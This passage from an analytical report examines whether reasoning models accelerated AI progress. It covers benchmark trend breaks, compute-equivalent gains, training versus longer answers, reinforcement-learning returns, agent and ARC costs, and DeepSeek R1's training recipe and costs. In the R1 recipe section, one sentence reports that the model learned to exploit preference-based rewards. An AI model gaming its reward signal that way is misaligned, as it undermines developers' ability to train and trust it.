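| o1, December 2024 | 1.6 (1.3 to 1.8) | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.2) |

These discontinuities are small. They are smaller than the four or five years that AI Impacts found in chess, and far smaller than the 57 years that o3's ARC-AGI-1 score suggests when compared with the scores of plain GPT models.

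The ranges in the table cover uncertainty about the reasoning model's score but not about the baseline, which matters more. The baseline of 6 points a year averages two very different periods. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the record had risen only to 126.5, with Claude 3 Opus. Non-reasoning models gained 11 points over the following year, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5.

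A forecaster in June 2024 could not have known about the later part of that rise. A line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slope of only 3 points a year, which would put o1-mini about two years ahead of the trend and o1 nearly four. But GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so the slope could be anywhere from zero to about 7 points a year. The jump was probably worth about one year of progress, and a few years at most.

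Epoch AI's fitted lines show a similar result without relying on any one model. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. This 4.7-point gap equals around nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

METR's original figures, which Epoch AI lists in the same analysis as the 8-point baseline, look quite different. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 18.7 minutes in June 2024. If we assume that horizons would have kept doubling every seven months from there, we can compare the first OpenAI reasoning models with that trend:

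| Model | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Distance from trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 24.5 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 1 month behind |
| o1, December 2024 | 33.6 minutes | 39.2 minutes | 1.6 months ahead |
| o3, April 2025 | 49.6 minutes | 91.3 minutes | 6 months ahead |

On this measure, the first reasoning model showed no jump, and the lead over the old trend built up over the following months. This is probably because METR's tasks require a model to use tools and carry out many actions, while early reasoning models had trained mainly on self-contained problems. The individual measurements are very imprecise, though, and the interval for o1 runs from 18 to 84 minutes. Epoch AI's April study, which used a newer set of METR tasks, did find a jump when it fitted lines to all the leading models.

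### The change in slope mattered more than the jump

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The faster trend line had reached 162 by June 2026. The slower one would have reached about 144 if it had continued after February 2025. Less than 5 points of that 18-point gap existed at the start, and the faster line's steeper slope added the other 13 or so.

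That 13-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The slower line stops at GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model. From then on, the faster line also includes the effects of other changes developers made, such as larger training runs, better data and better tools for agents. Nobody knows how quickly non-reasoning models would have improved if they had remained companies' main products.

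The ratio between the slopes is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which used data up to December 2025, found a rise from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The data are compatible with anything from a modest acceleration to a tripling of the pace, but it is hard to argue that there was no acceleration.

### Why the break appears before o1-preview

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should begin around September 2024. Several analyses put it earlier:

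| Analysis | Measure | Estimated break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores behind the ECI | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | ECI | 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | METR time horizons | October 2024 |
| Forum reanalysis | METR time horizons | Around April 2024 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break in the ECI runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even its latest date is before the release of o1-preview. The forum reanalysis repeatedly removed a random fifth of METR's data points and re-estimated the date. Half of its estimates fell between February and May 2024, and almost none fell later. Its date differs by about six months from Epoch AI's estimate from METR data, which shows how much these dates depend on the choice of models and the details of the fit.

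The April break doesn't rule out reasoning models as the start of the acceleration, because the method used to find it can date the break too early. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the breakpoint, which allows the slope to change but not the level. If progress actually jumped in September 2024 and then continued at a faster rate, the closest fit would start the steeper line months earlier, so that it had climbed high enough by the time of the jump.

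Epoch AI's two separate lines show how large this effect could be. They were 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, they meet after:

4.7 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

That is early February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released a reasoning model. We should therefore expect an estimated break around April even if reasoning models caused the whole acceleration. The early dates are weak evidence against that explanation.

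The non-reasoning models provide better evidence that the pace had changed earlier. They barely improved in the year after GPT-4, then gained 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, nearly as fast as reasoning models have improved since. Before any reasoning model was available, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled the best METR horizon of the previous November. In October 2024, an updated version reached 29.6 minutes, ahead of o1-preview's 22.2.

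### What else could explain it

One possible cause of the early acceleration is a less visible kind of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in early 2024, and other companies could have been rewarding their models for correct code or answers without training them to write long chains of thought. People who discussed the METR data suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was unusually good at software engineering. If they are right, the early and later accelerations partly share a cause, and the release of o1-preview is the wrong dividing line. But Anthropic has not published enough about its training to show whether they are.

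Better training data could also explain the speed-up. Companies were filtering their data more carefully and adding more programming material, which would help on many of the tests in the ECI and on nearly all of METR's tasks. If this were the cause, progress should have sped up gradually in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Better data explains less well why o1 scored 142.7 within a week of Gemini 2.0 Flash setting a new record for non-reasoning models at 135.2.

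The timing of releases could also make the pace appear to change. No model beat GPT-4's ECI score for almost a year, and then Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set nine new non-reasoning records in twelve months. Part of that burst may have been competitors catching up with an unusually strong model. Epoch AI tried to keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress by drawing straight lines between records and comparing the curves day by day, and its main conclusions held. This doesn't fully correct for GPT-4's effect, because a trend that starts from such a strong model will still look flat at first.

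The dates given for an acceleration are less certain than they appear, because noise in the data can look like a change of pace. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data in which progress never accelerated, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. On the real data, they found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below their threshold of two. Epoch AI's hinge analysis uses only 17 record-setting models. When Epoch AI resampled them, a single straight line scored better than a line with a bend in 10% to 20% of cases, depending on how heavily the score penalised the bend's extra complexity.

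The April 2026 study is harder to dismiss as noise, because a curve fitted only to noise should predict later models badly. Progress sped up in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. Some of the speed-up probably began before o1-preview, and reasoning models then added to it, most clearly in o1's scores. The data can't show which month the change began, and even the choice between spring and autumn is uncertain.

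### The trend since then

The faster ECI trend has held up fairly well. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the record score in Epoch AI's data rose at about 11 or 12 points a year. Between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose at about 15 points a year. Given the uncertainty in each score, this difference is too small to show a second acceleration.

No model set a record in July or August 2026, and the best score fell a point or two behind the line fitted to models up to June. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* then reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The line had predicted a record of 165 to 166 for September. The match may be slightly overstated, since Lee's figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is about a point higher than the one in the data used to fit the line. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra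 at 170 on mathematics tests alone and 164 on software engineering tests alone, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences between subjects equal several months of progress at the current pace.

METR's time horizons are less useful for recent models. In METR's original series, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20. The doubling time since o1 is 5.4 months if measured to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 3.9 months if measured to Claude Opus 4.5. One forum estimate, based on the newer version of METR's tests, is that horizons are growing about tenfold a year.

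By spring 2026, the leading models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An apparent sharp rise in the time horizon beyond that point may reflect the small number of very long tasks more than the model's ability.

By late 2026, AI's contribution to AI research had become another possible cause of acceleration. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

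That finding fits the ECI, which has risen at a roughly constant pace since late 2024. Both are evidence against the idea that reasoning models set off a self-reinforcing acceleration. If AI-assisted research later speeds up progress, the size of that speedup won't measure the effect that inventing reasoning models had in 2024, even though the AI systems doing the research are reasoning models.

Some recent progress has also come in answers given without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought, on a different set of tasks from METR's. The estimated horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the model was close to the test's upper limit. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a horizon of only 7 minutes by 2028. Training with reinforcement learning may have contributed to this gain,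 but a longer chain of thought when answering cannot have.

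## How much of the gain is left once the cost of longer answers is counted?

The ECI and METR's time horizons track what the best models can do at each date, but neither accounts for the cost of an answer. Reasoning models use far more computation per answer than their predecessors. If developers raised scores mainly by spending more on each question, a jump in spending explains part of the break in the trend.

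Take an invented test on which better training adds 5 points a year and each tenfold increase in spending per question adds 20. In year 3, developers begin to spend more:

| Year | Score at 1 cent per question | Best model's spending per question | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 1 cent | 30 |
| 2 | 35 | 1 cent | 35 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 cents | 60 |
| 4 | 45 | $1 | 85 |

The best score's yearly gain rises from 5 points to 25, while the score at a fixed cost of 1 cent still rises by 5 points a year. Scores can therefore start rising much faster without any change in the trend for scores per unit of compute.

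The example assumes that the year-2 model would also have gained 20 points from 10 cents' worth of computation, but that nobody chose to pay for it. If the extra computation would not have raised that model's score, then the score at 10 cents jumped in year 3, and the jump remains after accounting for cost.

### Converting the gain into training compute

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain, and they estimate it in three steps:

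1. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the pretraining compute of one company's non-reasoning models to their scores on a test.
2. Find where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
3. Divide that by the compute that went into the non-reasoning counterpart.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 50% and, according to the curve, one trained with 10²⁶ would score 75%. If reasoning training raises the first model's score to 75%, the compute-equivalent gain is 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁵ = 10.

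For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the gain over GPT-4o is about 9. Across three tests and several pairs of models, estimates range from about 1 to 100, with a central value near 10. Ho and Berg think that, at least on these tests, this is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Very little of the reasoning models' gain came from bigger training runs, since they probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

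The estimates are rough. Ho and Berg had few models with known compute, and they had to guess which ones share a base model. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, for example, rather than GPT-4o. They also fit the curve as if extra compute explained all the improvement among older models, although algorithms were getting better too. This makes pretraining compute look more productive than it was, so the method may understate the gain from reasoning. The gain also differs between tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget, it was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

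How much time is a factor of 10 worth? That depends on the usual pace of software progress, which is how fast better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability:

years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

A 2026 review from Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10x per year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. An earlier estimate, for pretraining alone, was 3x per year.

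| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Years equal to a factor of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 1.0 |
| 50 times | 0.6 |

For 2024, 3 is probably a better baseline than 10, because the estimate of 10 includes post-training and may already count some of what reasoning models contributed. With a baseline of 3, reasoning training delivered about two years of software progress at once.

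Developers were also making their training runs about five times larger each year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Combined with threefold annual software progress, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by 15 each year, so a tenfold increase takes about ten months. The first reasoning models' lead on the ECI was close to that, at about nine months.

Improvements of this size also come from better pretraining. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that nine months of work on pretraining methods cut the compute needed for a given capability more than tenfold, compared with the company's previous model. Part of that gain probably came from catching up with competitors.

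All these figures depend on which resource one counts. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) compares network designs using a measure much like compute-equivalent gain. One alternative design scored 1.03, slightly better than the baseline, when measured by arithmetic operations, but 0.82, clearly worse, when measured by training time.

Compute-equivalent gain counts training compute but not inference compute. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as much. That increase is within the range that Epoch AI predicted in 2023 would match ten times more training compute on most language tasks, so longer answers could account for the whole tenfold gain.

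### Training or longer answers?

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He used the same Epoch AI data and, like Ho and Berg, assumed that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ord plotted scores against average answer length on a logarithmic axis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results at different thinking budgets fall roughly along a straight line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result falls a little below it. The vertical distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result to the line shows how much training improved the score at equal answer length. The rest of the gain, along the line, comes from longer answers.

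| Test | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The mock AIME split is probably too extreme, because a straight line is unreliable at scores as low as the older model's. Ord found that, with any reasonable S-shaped curve, longer answers still contributed much more than training did.

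Ho and Berg found a roughly even split in the same data. They credited training with everything that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with extended thinking off. But the model's answers in that mode were still at least twice as long as its predecessor's, and Ord counts the benefit of that extra length as inference. The slope of Ord's line on MATH level 5, where answers grew up to 30 times longer, suggests how much this matters:

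28 points ÷ log₁₀(30) ≈ 19 points for each tenfold increase in length

At that rate, doubling the length adds about 6 points and tripling it adds about 9. Crediting those points to training would give it 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 35% to 44%. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the units, since Ho and Berg compared multiples of pretraining compute and Ord compared percentage points.

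Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This weakens Ord's argument less than it might seem, because if Anthropic also improved the base model, some of the 4 to 9 points gained at equal length came from that improvement, and reasoning training contributed even less.

A bigger problem is that Ord studied only one model family, from the very start of reasoning training. Later models had much more reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't split their gains the same way because each release also includes other improvements.

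Splitting the gain between training and longer answers can also mislead. Longer answers helped Claude because training had taught it to use them, while the original GPT-4 got little from thinking longer. The 28-point gain on MATH therefore needed both. Crediting it to answer length shows which cost grew, which is what Ord wanted to know, but it doesn't show that reasoning training was unimportant.

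Once a model can solve a problem with a long chain of thought, developers can train it, or a successor, to solve the same problem with a shorter one. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers only on problems that the model had mastered and had already solved more briefly. Average answer length fell by 20% to 40%, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty on thinking time and saw a similar effect on tests such as the AIME. The model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again to improve further. GPT-6 Astra's results without chain of thought suggest the same conclusion.

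Current models often write much more than a problem requires. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is designed to think for longer, used 138,000 on it.

Reasoning models can also do better at nearly the same price. According to ARC Prize, xAI's Grok 3 solved 5.5% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.0093 per puzzle, while Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model on its low setting, solved 16.5% at $0.0099. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one test.

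### Returns to reinforcement learning

If most of the early gain came from longer answers, could developers get further gains by doing more reinforcement learning instead? Ord argues that this would be very expensive, starting from OpenAI's two charts for o1. Ord reads each of their unlabelled compute axes as covering a hundredfold range. Over that range, extra inference compute took AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and extra reinforcement learning took it from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, which implies:

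10 times more reinforcement learning ≈ √10 ≈ 3 times more inference compute

A similar chart for o3 fits this slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increases 10,000-fold. Ord also estimates that matching a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Getting the same jump from reinforcement learning alone would then take a million (1,000²) times more training compute.

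Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had been doing so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total training bill by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that the other leading companies had room for about one more cheap tenfold increase. That would suggest slower progress from 2026 on, unless gains came from elsewhere. Growth in the ECI has not slowed so far, though better pretraining or more inference compute may have made up for weaker returns from reinforcement learning.

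The largest public study of these returns is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that a model's accuracy on held-out problems follows an S-curve as training continues:

gain so far = total possible gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, M is the amount at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The paper's best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2 in one comparison. At that value, a third of M brings 10% of the total gain and three times M brings 90%. The ninefold increase in compute between those two points therefore brings 80% of the gain, and further training on the same recipe adds little.

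The curves predicted later results well. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely matched the next 50,000. This makes reinforcement learning look more predictable, like pretraining, where developers have long used small runs to forecast large ones.

The ceiling supports Ord's pessimism, but Khatri and colleagues found ways to raise it. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. How much this training helps therefore depends heavily on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) proposes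 a scaling law for how pretraining compute changes the later learning curve.

Companies' own results from 2026 are good evidence against an early limit to progress. Microsoft AI reports steady improvement over thousands of updates, starting from a base model that had not been trained on a reasoning model's output. Meta reports similarly smooth gains, including on tasks that were not in the training data. But both companies describe the gains as log-linear, the same pattern as in OpenAI's charts for o1, so the results don't show that further progress will take little compute.

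The returns also vary by subject. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open-weight models on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one improved while the other got worse. The mix of training problems and the subject of the test also affected how well early results predicted later ones. The exchange rate Ord derived from AIME scores may therefore be quite wrong for other kinds of task.

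### What the same score costs a year later

ARC Prize publishes the cost per puzzle along with each score, so its tests are useful for tracking prices. It reports that the preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% at $4,560. Gaining those 12 points therefore raised the cost per puzzle about 175 times. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off in scores as typical of reasoning models when they think for longer. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

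The cost of matching o3's score then fell quickly. A forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.49 per puzzle, about a fiftieth of what o3 had cost eleven months earlier.

But dollar figures are only a rough guide to compute. The same comment puts o3's cheaper run at $200 per puzzle because ARC Prize was then using the prices of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, and the estimate for the same computation fell to $26.

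On ARC-AGI-2, scores rose while costs fell. The table combines figures from ARC Prize, from Chollet and colleagues, and from Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026), a roundup that cites ARC Prize.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | o3, high setting | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | $31 |
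| August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.6% | $0.25 |

The added software, from the company Poetiq, repeatedly refined the model's answers and raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at 38 times the cost. Less than a year later, DeepSeek's model scored higher for under a seven-hundredth of the price. Some of this progress may be specific to ARC puzzles, which developers had good reason to prepare for, so costs for ordinary work have probably fallen less.

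The best results on newer tests are expensive again. ARC Prize spent $26,000 running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, and $19,000 in OpenAI's setup, where the model's score was near-perfect. The better run cost less, probably in part because the model could reuse its earlier reasoning.

### The cost of long agent tasks

The cost of an answer matters more when a model works for hours than when it solves a short puzzle. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asked whether the time horizons METR measures were growing partly because each new model was more expensive to run. If costs grew faster than the horizons, models would become less competitive with people even as they became more capable.

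Ord used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different spending limits. Dividing the spending limit by the horizon gives a cost per hour of human work replaced. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher for the longest tasks each model could manage, where o3 reached $350 an hour.

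Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that rising spending was driving part of METR's trend. But METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from o1's price, and Ord warned that the true costs might be several times lower.

A 2026 forum analysis of METR's individual test runs reached the opposite conclusion. Successful runs on tasks close to a model's 50% time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share did not rise from one leading model to the next. Horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at one thirty-second of the human cost.

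The two analyses differ mainly in how they calculate an hourly cost. Ord divided the spending limit needed to reach a horizon by the length of that horizon. But a model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to cover those. For GPT-5, this meant dividing something like the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

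The 3% figure is probably too favourable, because a model may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs made o1 and o3 look more expensive but still produced no upward trend. The newer analysis also covers more models, so it is better evidence of whether costs have been rising relative to human wages. Total spending per task has risen, but mainly because the tasks are longer.

### The break depends on the budget

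At equal answer length, the break nearly disappears. Ord's split leaves training with between 8% and 38% of the total gain. We can apply those shares, very roughly, to a tenfold compute-equivalent gain:

10^0.08 ≈ 1.2 and 10^0.38 ≈ 2.4

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out four months after the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Ord compared it with. At the usual rate of 3 to 10 times a year, software progress over four months would be a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The first Claude reasoning model was therefore roughly on the earlier trend, after adjusting for its longer answers.

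With a larger token budget per question, performance jumped suddenly, at least on AIME. GPT-4o scored about 61 points lower with a vote over 64 answers than o1 did with a single answer. If o1's answers were 20 to 60 times as long as GPT-4o's, which was the difference between the two Claude models, the vote used at least as many tokens as o1 did.

Older models could sometimes make good use of extra computation. Greenblatt's search made GPT-4o much better at ARC-AGI-1, but it relied on the puzzles' examples, which let a program test each attempt. Without such a test, developers had no general way to turn 30 times more computation into much better answers. That situation matches the version of the invented example in which the year-2 model had no use for 10 cents.

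It is harder to say whether scores at a fixed cost have also been rising faster since 2024. The price of a given ARC-AGI-1 score fell fiftyfold within a year, which is very fast, but there is no good earlier figure to compare it with, because plain language models before o1 scored so low on that test. Recent estimates of software progress don't settle the question either, because they count only training compute and so treat some of the benefit of longer answers as greater efficiency.

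The jump also came later for people with smaller budgets. A score of 75% on ARC-AGI-1 was possible in principle for $26 per puzzle in December 2024, but not for 50 cents or less until November 2025.

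## Why could other laboratories copy reasoning models so quickly and cheaply?

Other laboratories could copy reasoning models quickly and cheaply mainly because reasoning training is a small addition to a base model, and by late 2024 good base models were free to download. Training a reasoning model was therefore inexpensive, although using one to answer hard questions was expensive at first. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview and published its method, and university groups were soon training small reasoning models for a few hundred dollars or less.

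### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own 671-billion-parameter base model, using problems and rewards but no worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which took about 198 hours on 512 chips. A majority vote among its answers raised the score to 86.7%.

The score mostly climbed steadily, but it jumped at update 8,200 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at that point, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. R1-Zero also suddenly began using the word "wait" more often around then, after update 8,000, and the new limit may explain part of that increase too. R1-Zero soon solved 90% to 95% of the easier MATH problems, while its score on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

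R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four steps:

1. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones, had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style, and trained the base model on the results.
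2. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. A final 1,700 updates of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 updates, because the model learned to exploit them.

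The table shows the scores at each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests over a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after step 1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| R1 after step 2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after step 3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
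| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

Compared with R1-Zero, R1's longer training recipe added only two points on the AIME and slightly lowered the score on GPQA Diamond. It also made the model much better at programming and pleasant to use. A laboratory that only wanted to reproduce the gains in mathematics could therefore skip most of the recipe.

Some researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But DeepSeek acknowledged that it had trained its base model on web text that included AI-written material, including many answers from OpenAI models.

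To check whether such text was necessary, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. This shows that the method can work without text from o1, but not what R1 was trained on. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure about R1 either, but thought other laboratories' replications meant that copying wasn't needed to explain it.

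### What the reasoning stage cost

Shortly after R1's release, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) put the cost of its reasoning stage at about $1 million. That September, DeepSeek gave its own figure of $294,000 in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The table compares this with the base model's cost from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Both DeepSeek figures assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

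| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model and its own brief post-training | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The reasoning stage therefore cost about 5% as much as the base model.

Epoch AI's estimate was a little over three times too high, which is close given so many unknowns, but partly because two errors offset each other. DeepSeek had not yet said how many answers R1-Zero generated per update, so Epoch AI used the settings from one of the company's earlier papers. That implied about 520 million answers of 4,000 tokens each, or 2.1 trillion tokens. The real number of answers was 5.3 million. Even at 10,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero would have generated only 53 billion tokens, a fortieth of Epoch AI's figure. At the chip efficiency Epoch AI assumed, the run would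 then have cost about a fifth of the estimate. It cost more than that, so DeepSeek's chips must have run much less efficiently, which suggests that a better-organised laboratory could have repeated the run for less.

Neither of DeepSeek's totals includes failed experiments, earlier research or salaries. R1's total leaves out trial runs on a model with about 30 billion parameters, as well as DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts at tree search and step-by-step rewards. One example from another laboratory shows how quickly such work adds up. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters) for a single stage of post-training. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours:

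4 × 256 × 36 = 36,864 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at $2 per hour

That is a quarter of the reported cost of R1's entire reasoning stage, spent on choosing one number.

How large might the hidden costs be? Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share of three companies' research computing budgets that went into the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for another Chinese company, MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, the full computing cost behind V3 and R1 would be between:

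$5.87 million ÷ 0.226 ≈ $26 million and $5.87 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ $61 million

This is only an illustration, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows its share. But it's a more realistic guide than $294,000 to the cost of developing R1 from scratch.

A follower can avoid some of this spending. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that companies can train on a leading model's outputs or study its behaviour. Knowing that something is possible also helps a company decide what to try. Followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. Z.ai doesn't fit this prediction. MiniMax does, but its share falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded. So the three companies provide very little evidence on how much followers save.

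A strong base model is harder to do without. DeepSeek first tried its reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve, and their answers got longer but more repetitive. The method began to work well at 32 billion parameters. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which had extra training in mathematics, also improved, so size isn't the only factor. Epoch AI concludes that having a good, cheap and fast base model was most of the difficulty in making R1.

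### Repeating the training and copying the outputs

Some other laboratories repeated the reinforcement learning themselves, while others used distillation, training their models on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek encouraged distillation. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* notes that R1's licence lets anyone train on the model's outputs. OpenAI, by contrast, hid o1's full chain of thought from users.

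DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, using the 800,000 examples from step 3 and no reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, three times GPT-4o's 9.3%, though it did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and on one of the two programming tests. DeepSeek also compared both routes on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
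| --- | --- | --- |
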